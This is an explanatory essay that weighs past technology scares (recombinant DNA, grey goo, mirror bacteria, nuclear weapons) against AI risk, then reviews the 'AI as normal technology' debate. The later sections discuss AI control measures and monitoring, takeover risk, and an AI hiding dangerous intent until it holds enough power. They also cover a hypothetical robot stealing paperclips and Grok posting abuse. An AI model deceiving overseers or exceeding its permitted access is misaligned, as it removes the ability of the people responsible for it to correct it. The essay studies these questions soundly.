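In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They had no practical applications yet to weigh against the danger, although the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) expressed confidence that there would be some. They also had little evidence about the danger. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who wondered how anyone could find out what the risk was without taking some of it.

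They decided, though not unanimously, to resume most experiments on two conditions, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes. Researchers had to build containment into the design of each experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these conditions into detailed guidelines in 1976.

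The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest. The lowest was ordinary good practice in a hospital laboratory, and the highest required airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through glove ports. The guidelines also used a newer idea, biological containment, which in effect tightened the natural limits on replicators by using bacteria that could hardly live outside the laboratory. Most researchers used a strain called K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. For riskier work they had to use weakened versions that needed nutrients found only in the laboratory and were sensitive to sunlight and bile. On average, only one such bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside. For the strictest level of biological containment, researchers also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

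Many people outside the field were not reassured. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, likened the research at Harvard and MIT to releasing Frankenstein bugs in the sewer, as Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* recounts. The city halted the higher-risk experiments for six months while a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none.

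### Why the rules were relaxed

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Roy Curtiss, who had gone along with the pause and sat on the NIH advisory committee, came to the same view and urged the agency to relax the rules for K-12, according to the National Library of Medicine. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest kinds. It kept loosening the rules every few months. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating any actual hazard.

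That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by Laplace's rule a million experiments without a disaster still leave about an even chance of at least one in the next million. The biological reasons deserve more weight. K-12 was badly suited to life in the gut, and the foreign DNA usually amounted to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own, so the result was still an ordinary laboratory bacterium with one extra gene.

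Susan Wright, a historian of the controversy, thinks the NIH planned its safety tests to reassure the public. In Wright's account, reported in Grist, scientists discussed testing known pathogens but chose weakened bacteria instead. One of them said that using pathogens would go "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense". Wright says that even the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumors, and that the researchers never published that result in a major journal. This is a critic's version, but the complaint about the choice of bacteria is fair, because a test on a weakened strain can show only that the weakened strain is safe. However, most laboratories were using that type of strain.

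### A false alarm or a sensible precaution?

This case partly supports critics of ruin reasoning. The people who raised the alarm were leading experts worried about their own research, like some AI researchers today, and they appear to have been wrong about most of what they feared. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of the research did not accidentally produce any new epidemic pathogen.

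Unlike the millennium bug, this case provided a rough test of the precautions, because the NIH relaxed the rules while the number of experiments grew enormously. No epidemic followed, so the strict containment of K-12 was probably unnecessary. Nobody has run the same test with dangerous pathogens, because laboratories still keep those under containment.

The case is much weaker evidence that such fears would have blocked the technology. The pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and by 1983 bacteria were making insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Berg later suggested that the early caution had helped the technology succeed, and a single set of rules did calm the public.

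Most of the scientists also feared new diseases and more cancer, which would have fallen short of ruin. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer came closer to ruin reasoning in 1976, when he warned that the spread of new gene combinations would be irreversible and that weakened bacteria might not be enough protection. Someone who refused any risk of ruin could not have agreed to end the pause, since nobody at Asilomar could rule out a disaster. The majority ended it because they thought containment made the risk small enough to accept while they learned more. Recombinant DNA is therefore a good counterexample to the strict rule of refusing any risk of ruin, but it fits quite well with refusing only risks above some threshold.

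### Grey goo

Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. This became known as the grey goo problem. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made the first detailed attempt to calculate whether it could happen. He began with the worst case. The smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. With unlimited food and no other obstacles, one such machine could convert the carbon in all living things into copies of itself in about two hours.

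Freitas then described obstacles the replicators would face. Replicators carried by the wind from a single starting point would need about a month to cover the globe, though releasing them in many places could make this much faster. Existing designs for such machines needed much more sulfur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower. Rocks hold too little energy to be worth consuming. If the machines destroyed less than 0.4% to 10% of the world's biomass a year, plants might grow back as fast as they disappeared.

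The most important limit was heat. Building a kilogram of machine would release about 100 million joules, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer. In balance,

heat from the sun + heat from the replicators = 4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴

where *R* is the radius of the Earth, *T* is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant, and ε measures how readily the surface gives off heat. The faster the machines work, the hotter the planet gets. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the replicators would eat the second half of the living world.

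| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming) | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 100°C (water boils) | 12 days |

Heat would start to slow the machines early. If they kept the planet at 27°C, they would reach the heat limit after converting only 0.001% of the world's biomass. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months instead of half an hour. Freitas concluded that people watching for hot spots would have time to respond.

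This would warn the world but wouldn't stop the machines, and the warning depends on the machines being inefficient. A machine that wasted a thousandth as much energy could complete its last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around it. Freitas knew of no such design, and noted that plants, after eons of evolution, do only a few times better than 100 million joules per kilogram. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, Peter McCluskey (2000) disputed the assumption that all the heat would hold the replicators back. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed Hal Finney's objection that the proposed defenses needed far more advanced technology than the goo did. Those defenses included tiny robots that would inspect every cell on the planet. By the time anyone could build them, Finney wrote, grey goo "could have wiped out the world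 ten times over".

Freitas also took the fear seriously. He thought goo was very unlikely to arise by accident, because making a machine that could eat every kind of living thing would take long, deliberate work. But he called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves, and for satellites to detect the heat such machines would give off.

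In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturers would have no reason to build a free-living replicator, because it would be harder to build than a small factory and less useful. The factory's machines, fixed in place, could make products atom by atom, and even parts for another factory, using purified chemicals and instructions from outside. They would not need to move around, feed on natural materials or evolve. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted to prohibit free-living replicators, since somebody might build one on purpose, but they were more worried about new weapons.

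The same summer, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The report found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. It gave priority to research on whether nanoparticles, which companies were already making, harm health or the environment.

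Nobody has built Drexler's assembler since then, so the fear of grey goo has never been tested. People often cite it as a scare that came to nothing, but the assembler cannot be counted among the technologies that people feared, used and found harmless. The case does show that the useful version of a technology may not need the property that frightened people, in which case engineers can leave it out.

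### Mirror life

The most recent fear of this kind concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which contain the same atoms but are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Adamala had been trying to make a mirror cell but stopped. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away but might escape several of the limits on natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize and break down invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so those of people, animals and plants might respond poorly to mirror bacteria. Viruses that kill bacteria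 would probably be unable to infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Lack of food seems more likely to limit them, since most natural food would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness, and the co-authors thought these might be enough.

They recommended a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They did not want to restrict work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on mirror cells, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss how much of the preparatory research should stop. These recommendations are not binding, but a funding agency that follows them can make the work very difficult.

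This is ruin reasoning in practice, and it has attracted little of the ridicule that Andreessen and LeCun direct at the fear of AI. One reason is probably that refusal gives up little. Researchers can pursue most of the expected benefits with mirror molecules alone, whereas refusing the polio vaccine would have left thousands of children paralyzed every year. Another is that Adamala and her co-authors explained why each known limit might fail, rather than just saying that nobody can rule out a disaster. If the moratorium holds, nobody will ever find out whether they were right, just as nobody found out how dangerous nuclear-powered cars would have been.

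### Self-propagation as a distinguishing feature

AI would not be the first technology able to spread without help. The live polio vaccine can pass from a vaccinated child to other people, which usually protects them but has occasionally caused outbreaks of polio. Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades. Since harmless or mostly beneficial technologies have also had this ability, it does not by itself set AI apart.

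Recombinant DNA is a weaker example of this than it appears. The bacteria copied themselves in the flask, but biologists had chosen and sometimes crippled them so that they would rarely survive or spread outside it. Their good record is evidence that replicators are safe when they cannot spread, but much weaker evidence about those that can.

Spreading does not by itself make something dangerous. Dandelions, for example, spread every summer without endangering anyone. Self-propagation mainly increases the harm that one mistake can do, and the chance of a very bad outcome depends on what the copies do and how soon something stops them. Biologists could name the limits on the spread of E. coli K-12 and test them by feeding the bacteria to animals. The equivalent evidence for self-propagating AI would show how much computing power stray copies could obtain and how quickly people could find them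 and switch them off.

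## Were the fears about nuclear weapons right?

A nuclear weapon cannot copy itself, and it stays in its bunker until somebody moves it. Edward Teller made a related point in an October 1945 letter to Enrico Fermi, in which he dismissed the fear of igniting the atmosphere. He wrote that the danger of a hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

People feared that governments would use the bomb on cities, that they would race to build more, that the race would almost certainly end in nuclear war, and that such a war would end civilization. The United States did bomb two cities, and governments did race to build more bombs. The race has not led to nuclear war, and scientists still disagree about how much of civilization would survive one.

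### The bomb and the arms race

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago advised the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the United States revealed the weapon. It argued that secrecy would help for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science, and that buying up the world's uranium wouldn't work either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. The scientists thought rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and then seeking international control of uranium.

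The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. If anything, the seven scientists underestimated the arms race. They expected that within ten years a bomb might destroy ten square miles of a city. The bomb tested at Castle Bravo nine years later was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

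They predicted less well how countries would protect themselves. They doubted that the threat of retaliation would offer much protection, because an attacker could hide bombs in American cities beforehand and set them all off at once. They thought that without international control, the only effective defense would be to scatter the country's industry and population. The United States never did this on any large scale, and nobody attacked it with nuclear weapons.

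### Forecasts of certain war

Predictions of nuclear war have a much worse record. *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, by the political scientist Mueller (2018), collects several. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. In 1979 the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) includes a CIA director's view that a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable", but China has had the bomb since 1964 without a nuclear war following.

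Snow's forecast applied only if the arms race continued and more countries joined it. According to Goldstein and Miller, Snow expected twelve countries to be able to make the material for bombs by 1965, and John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 of ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the next election. Only five countries had tested a bomb by then, and nine have nuclear weapons now. But the combined American and Soviet arsenal kept growing through the 1960s, and none of those weapons went off in war or by accident, so the condition explains only part of Snow's error.

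Snow's argument relied on this error. He admitted that an arms control agreement would carry some risk, but weighing that risk against the certainty of disaster without one made the choice easy. If "certainty" meant even a 95% chance per decade, the odds against getting from 1960 to 2026 without such an explosion were about 400 million to one.

Russell was more careful in 1955, when he, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. They wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race", but that none of the experts they relied on would call the worst results certain. They were sure only that any future world war would be nuclear. There hasn't been another world war, so neither the warning nor the prediction has been tested.

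### Eighty years at 1% a year

Mueller concludes from the failed forecasts that either we are "the luckiest people in history" or the risks have been overstated, but we could also have avoided a substantial risk with ordinary luck. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, then by the formula for repeated gambles, the chance of at least one in 80 years is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. The chance of avoiding one is therefore about 45%, slightly lower than the chance of calling a coin toss correctly. The table gives the results for other yearly risks.

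| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of at least one in 80 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 92% |
| 1% | 55% | 45% |
| 5% | 98% | 2% |
| 10% | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5% or 10%. It barely distinguishes the smaller ones, since it favors 0.01% a year over 1% by only about 2 to 1. (Observation selection effects hardly matter here, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them.)

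Several people have tried to narrow the range. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2018) considers three ways a nuclear war could have started over 66 years: directly from a crisis, through an accident or misperception, and out of a conventional war. It puts the overall chance above 50%, which works out to a little over 1% a year. An essay from the Federation of American Scientists reaches a similar figure by elimination. Ten years seems too short an average wait for a nuclear catastrophe and a thousand years too long, so a hundred is the only power of ten left. This argument organizes intuitions but adds no evidence. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall 2022) says only that the yearly risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, which, measured in powers of ten, means anything above one in 10,000.

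Rendall argues that nuclear war is inevitable in the long run if nothing changes, just as we can be confident that a city with ten murders a year will have another within the decade. The statistics work the same way even though people cause the danger. But the conclusion depends on the yearly risk not falling toward zero, and Rendall accepts that if the risk is low enough, people may solve the problem before a war happens.

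### Three near misses

Near misses can be better evidence of the risk than the number of peaceful years. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that no unintended nuclear explosion has ever occurred, but that a long list of accidents and errors has made one more likely. The three best-known cases involve a bomber, a submarine and a warning system, and people dispute how close each came to disaster.

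On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each roughly 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One parachuted down and went through most of the steps it would have taken over an enemy target. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Defenders of the design reply that the switch did what it was designed to do. Investigators found the other bomb's switch turned to "armed", but the crash had apparently moved the indicator, and the bomb had not completed the other steps needed to explode.

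On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signaling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, a senior officer named Vasily Arkhipov helped calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain ever gave the order. Arkhipov himself placed the tense moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American planes flew low overhead and fired past it. Historians disagree about whether the captain needed Arkhipov's consent to fire the torpedo.

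On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds, not rocket flames. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and skeptics think his superiors would have waited for radar confirmation before acting. Others reply that his superiors would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when the Soviet leadership seriously feared an American attack.

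These disputes greatly affect the estimated risk of nuclear war. Suppose there have been ten incidents this serious. If each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was about 65%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 10%. Researchers can't measure which figure is closer because they can't repeat events like the Cuban missile crisis.

People also disagree about whether the world survived these incidents by luck or because its safeguards worked. Rendall thinks it was both. A plane lands safely mostly because of its pilot and engineers, but planes do sometimes crash, so each safe landing also depends a little on luck.

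### Would nuclear war be ruin?

The signatories of the 1955 manifesto mainly feared that radioactive fallout from many hydrogen bombs might drift around the world and kill everybody, most of them slowly. Few scientists now expect fallout alone to do that, and since the 1980s they have worried more about smoke.

If soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere in large enough amounts, it would block sunlight for years, because no rain falls there to wash it out, and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists call this nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The blasts and fires kill 27 million people, and about 255 million more have no food by the end of the second year. In the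 largest scenario, the United States, Russia and their allies use 4,400 bigger warheads, killing 360 million people directly and leaving more than five billion without food. These figures assume that countries stop trading food.

Critics doubt that so much soot would rise so high. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet much. Other researchers, including Alan Robock, who also worked on the 2022 study, objected that the team had modeled a thinly built suburb with too little to burn. The burning of Kuwait's oil wells gives the critics some support. In 1991 several scientists predicted that the smoke might disrupt the weather across Asia, but most of it never got high enough. A burning city, however, might create its own storm and carry soot higher than the oil fires did.

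The US National Academies reviewed the question in 2025 and did not settle it. Their committee traced the effects from the number of weapons through fires, smoke, climate and crops to society. It found large gaps in the data, especially about how much material would burn and how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

Some of the most alarming comparisons overstate the damage by treating energy as a measure of destruction. Schell (1982) equated the roughly 50,000 warheads then in existence with 1.6 million Hiroshima bombs, which is correct for their energy but not for the destruction they could cause. Mueller points out that a one-megaton bomb releases 100 times as much energy as a ten-kiloton bomb but destroys things only about six times as far away, so it devastates an area about 36 times as large.

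Even in the worst scenario that Xia and colleagues modeled, roughly a billion people would still have food after two years. That would be by far the greatest disaster in history, but nobody knows how to estimate the chance that the survivors could never rebuild. If, for illustration, nuclear war had a 1% chance each year and one such war in twenty led to ruin, the risk of ruin over 80 years would be about 4%, twice what Scott Aaronson would accept for the sake of AI.

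### Why it has not happened

The usual explanation is deterrence. Winston Churchill predicted in 1955 that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror", since neither side could attack without expecting an attack in return. Mueller thinks the leaders of the great powers needed no such threat, because they had just been through the Second World War and did not want a third. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the records of the Warsaw Pact and found that all its war scenarios began with an attack by NATO. Wilson, another skeptic, sees "doubtful successes and proven failures" in the record of deterrence. For example, British nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982.

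Scarce material explains why so few countries have the bomb, but not why countries that already had thousands of warheads didn't use them. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and separating it takes a large industrial plant that is hard to hide. The Chicago scientists saw this in 1945 and proposed rationing uranium ore. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on the same bottleneck, because inspectors can check where a country's uranium and plutonium go. Mueller adds that dozens of countries considered building a bomb and most decided it was too expensive and too provocative.

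The past 80 years without a war between great powers may owe more to chance than people tend to think. Rendall notes that great powers have fought each other about twice a century in modern times. At that rate, there would be about a 20% chance of 80 years without such a war, even without nuclear weapons.

These accounts are probably all partly true, because they explain different things. Deterrence may have restrained Soviet and American leaders, but it had no effect on whether the switch in the bomb at Goldsboro worked.

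Treaties now contribute less than they did. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), published in Russian, reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two were not talking. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported that China was resisting a three-way treaty and pointed to its smaller arsenal. In November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. Arms Control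 Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported plans for talks in December. The world still has about 12,000 warheads, roughly a sixth of the peak.

### Nuclear weapons and AI

The fears about nuclear weapons were well founded, which shows that fears of ruin are not always foolish. Some of the best-informed people of the time, including several who had worked on the bomb, warned of a danger to the whole species, and that danger still exists. If a list of needless scares includes nuclear technology, the entry could reasonably refer only to reactors.

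Snow and Morgenthau went wrong by presenting a serious risk as a certainty, and decades without nuclear war have made them look foolish. Paul Christiano's estimate of roughly 10% for an AI takeover within a year is different because, if it is right, there will most likely be no takeover in that year. But if the estimate stayed at 10% every year, twenty years without a takeover would be strong evidence against it, because it implies only a 12% chance of that happening.

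Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons make AI look worse. A bomb has no aims, so people can prevent nuclear war by deciding not to start one. Mueller's explanation of the long peace, that the people in charge did not want a war, depends on this. So does deterrence, which works on leaders who fear for their own lives and cities. Neither gives much reassurance about a machine that acts on its own goals, if people ever build one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, where a threat normally comes from a person or group with both the intent and the means to do harm. It notes that very powerful AI systems could themselves become a threat if people lost control of them. A warhead cannot become a threat in this way. Whether AI can depends on its agency, which people cannot determine by comparing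 it with bombs.

AI may also be harder to control because it doesn't depend on a scarce material. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons required enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. The basic techniques are widely known, and they think rival states can match the best systems within months. Advanced chips are scarce and large data centers are hard to hide, so governments have some means of controlling the training of the largest models. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. Kapoor and Narayanan do not conclude that AI threatens ruin. They think governments should put less effort into keeping AI from spreading and more into helping society withstand its misuse.

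Other differences make AI look less dangerous. Nuclear weapons exist to destroy things, and armies keep many of them ready to launch within minutes. Companies build AI mainly to do useful work, and most of it harms nobody in normal use. The bombings of August 1945 also showed that one bomb could destroy a city, whereas no AI system has caused destruction on anything like that scale. People who fear ruin from AI must therefore show that such harm is possible at all, which the signatories of 1955 hardly had to do.

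However, AI's usefulness also means that a country would lose a great deal by giving it up. Governments could leave their warheads in silos for decades because, as Mueller says, the weapons had almost no military use, and a country that gave them up would lose little in everyday life. The Chicago scientists said they had built the bomb so quickly because they feared Germany would build one first. Companies and governments that develop AI have the same fear of rivals, and they also expect to make money from the technology.

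## What is the case that AI resembles electricity and the internet?

Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about nuclear-style controls are part of a broader view of AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to change society over decades, as other general-purpose technologies (those used across most of the economy) have done. They think people can keep it under control as a tool without a technical breakthrough. They call this their median forecast and give no probabilities.

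*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that a new AI capability affects society only through a long chain of events, and that people can intervene at many points along it. On this view, benefits and harms arise when people use AI, and the limits on its power lie mostly outside the software, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. This differs from critics' frequent use of electricity as an example of a needless scare, and it does not rely on sorting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal" and putting AI in the safe group. If this is right, it is the kind of evidence that was available for electric wires and vaccines, a reason to expect that something will stop the damage from spreading.

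### From invention to everyday use

The essay divides the chain into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Costly hardware, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
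| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | An AI code editor | Real-world testing, where mistakes are expensive |
| Adoption | A person or company decides to use the product | People making simple apps with AI | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organizations adapt to it | Extreme personalization | Reorganizing work, and changing laws and customs |

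New technologies can take decades to spread. The essay cites Paul David's study of electrification, which found that electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to give workers more freedom and change how they hired and trained them, and each industry had to work out these changes by experiment.

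Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. ChatGPT's "thinking" models reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. A company can now deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they still have to work out what to do with it.

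Turning a method into a product can also be slow. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a car learns from real roads and its makers can expand the tests only as fast as safety allows. Medicine has similar problems. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

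The argument depends least on invention and is meant to hold however fast researchers improve their methods. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore puzzled when their essay gained readers in 2025 after GPT-5 disappointed people. They replied that a weak model doesn't support their view, nor would a breakthrough undermine it. The thesis has to be tested mainly against how people use AI, and much less against what AI can do.

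### Capability and power

According to the guide, the economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The safety argument depends on distinguishing capability from power, which the essay defines as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan still defends the distinction, and his October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), is named after it.

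On this account, the fear of AI involves two causal steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be prevented, so they try to give powerful systems goals that match people's, an approach called alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing but think people can decide how much power to give AI systems.

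Engineers already have many ways to control AI. They can give a program only the access it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. The self-driving car industry gives this view some support. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its license and fell behind.

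The distinction is a good one, because a system with no access to money, machines or networks can do little, however clever it is. But to keep a capable system from gaining dangerous power, people must withhold that access, although the essay admits that letting AI do larger jobs from start to finish will be "an ever-present temptation". The system must also be unable to get the access some other way.

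*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, disagrees most with the second condition. The group, which makes forecasts about AI, expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. It agrees that control can work while AI is close to human level and would buy valuable time. But it compares a hostile superintelligence to a foreign intelligence service. Good passwords and spam filters protect people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined spy agency, which is why the CIA also worries about its own employees' loyalty. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will have AI to help them too, so no AI system will be far ahead of people who use AI. They predict, for example, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections.

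The paperclip example also relies on the assumption that a dangerous system would show signs of danger in small jobs. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would not be caught this way. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. LeCun and Tegmark disagreed about a similar question in Toronto.

### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts are among the most careful institutions in the world, but the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. For example, after an untested update in 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

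People can also start using AI before their institutions adopt it. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys seem to have measured different things. Many doctors had tried AI without waiting for their hospitals, but it is much less clear how often it affected a patient's treatment.

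The disagreement about AI laboratories matters more. Most of the group's case depends on adoption by the laboratories, governments and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, have expert staff, and can use a new model the day it works. If they use AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), its capabilities could grow enormously while the typical factory ran as before. Military adoption is harder to observe, but the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025.

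Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. The omission is reasonable in an essay mainly about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in any argument that catastrophe is unlikely.

They answer that self-improvement may produce a better design but can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world, such as the time it takes to test a drug on people. They concede in a footnote to the guide that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. Narayanan (2026) said much the same in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers. He said the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, though no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said that AI researchers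 and programmers had faced the question of how to adapt before lawyers or journalists did, because AI was advancing so fast at research and programming. The AI Futures Project had predicted that AI's developers would be among the first to feel its effects.

### Adoption and jobs in late 2026

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, the economic half of the thesis looks good. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a quarter of American workplaces use AI. That is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier, but it is hardly a sudden transformation. Use varies widely. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees.

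Profits are changing even more slowly. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI somewhere. (Small workplaces, which use AI less, probably explain much of the gap between this and the figure of one quarter.) Eighty percent said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The few companies that gained most had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, much as factory owners once had to redesign theirs around electricity.

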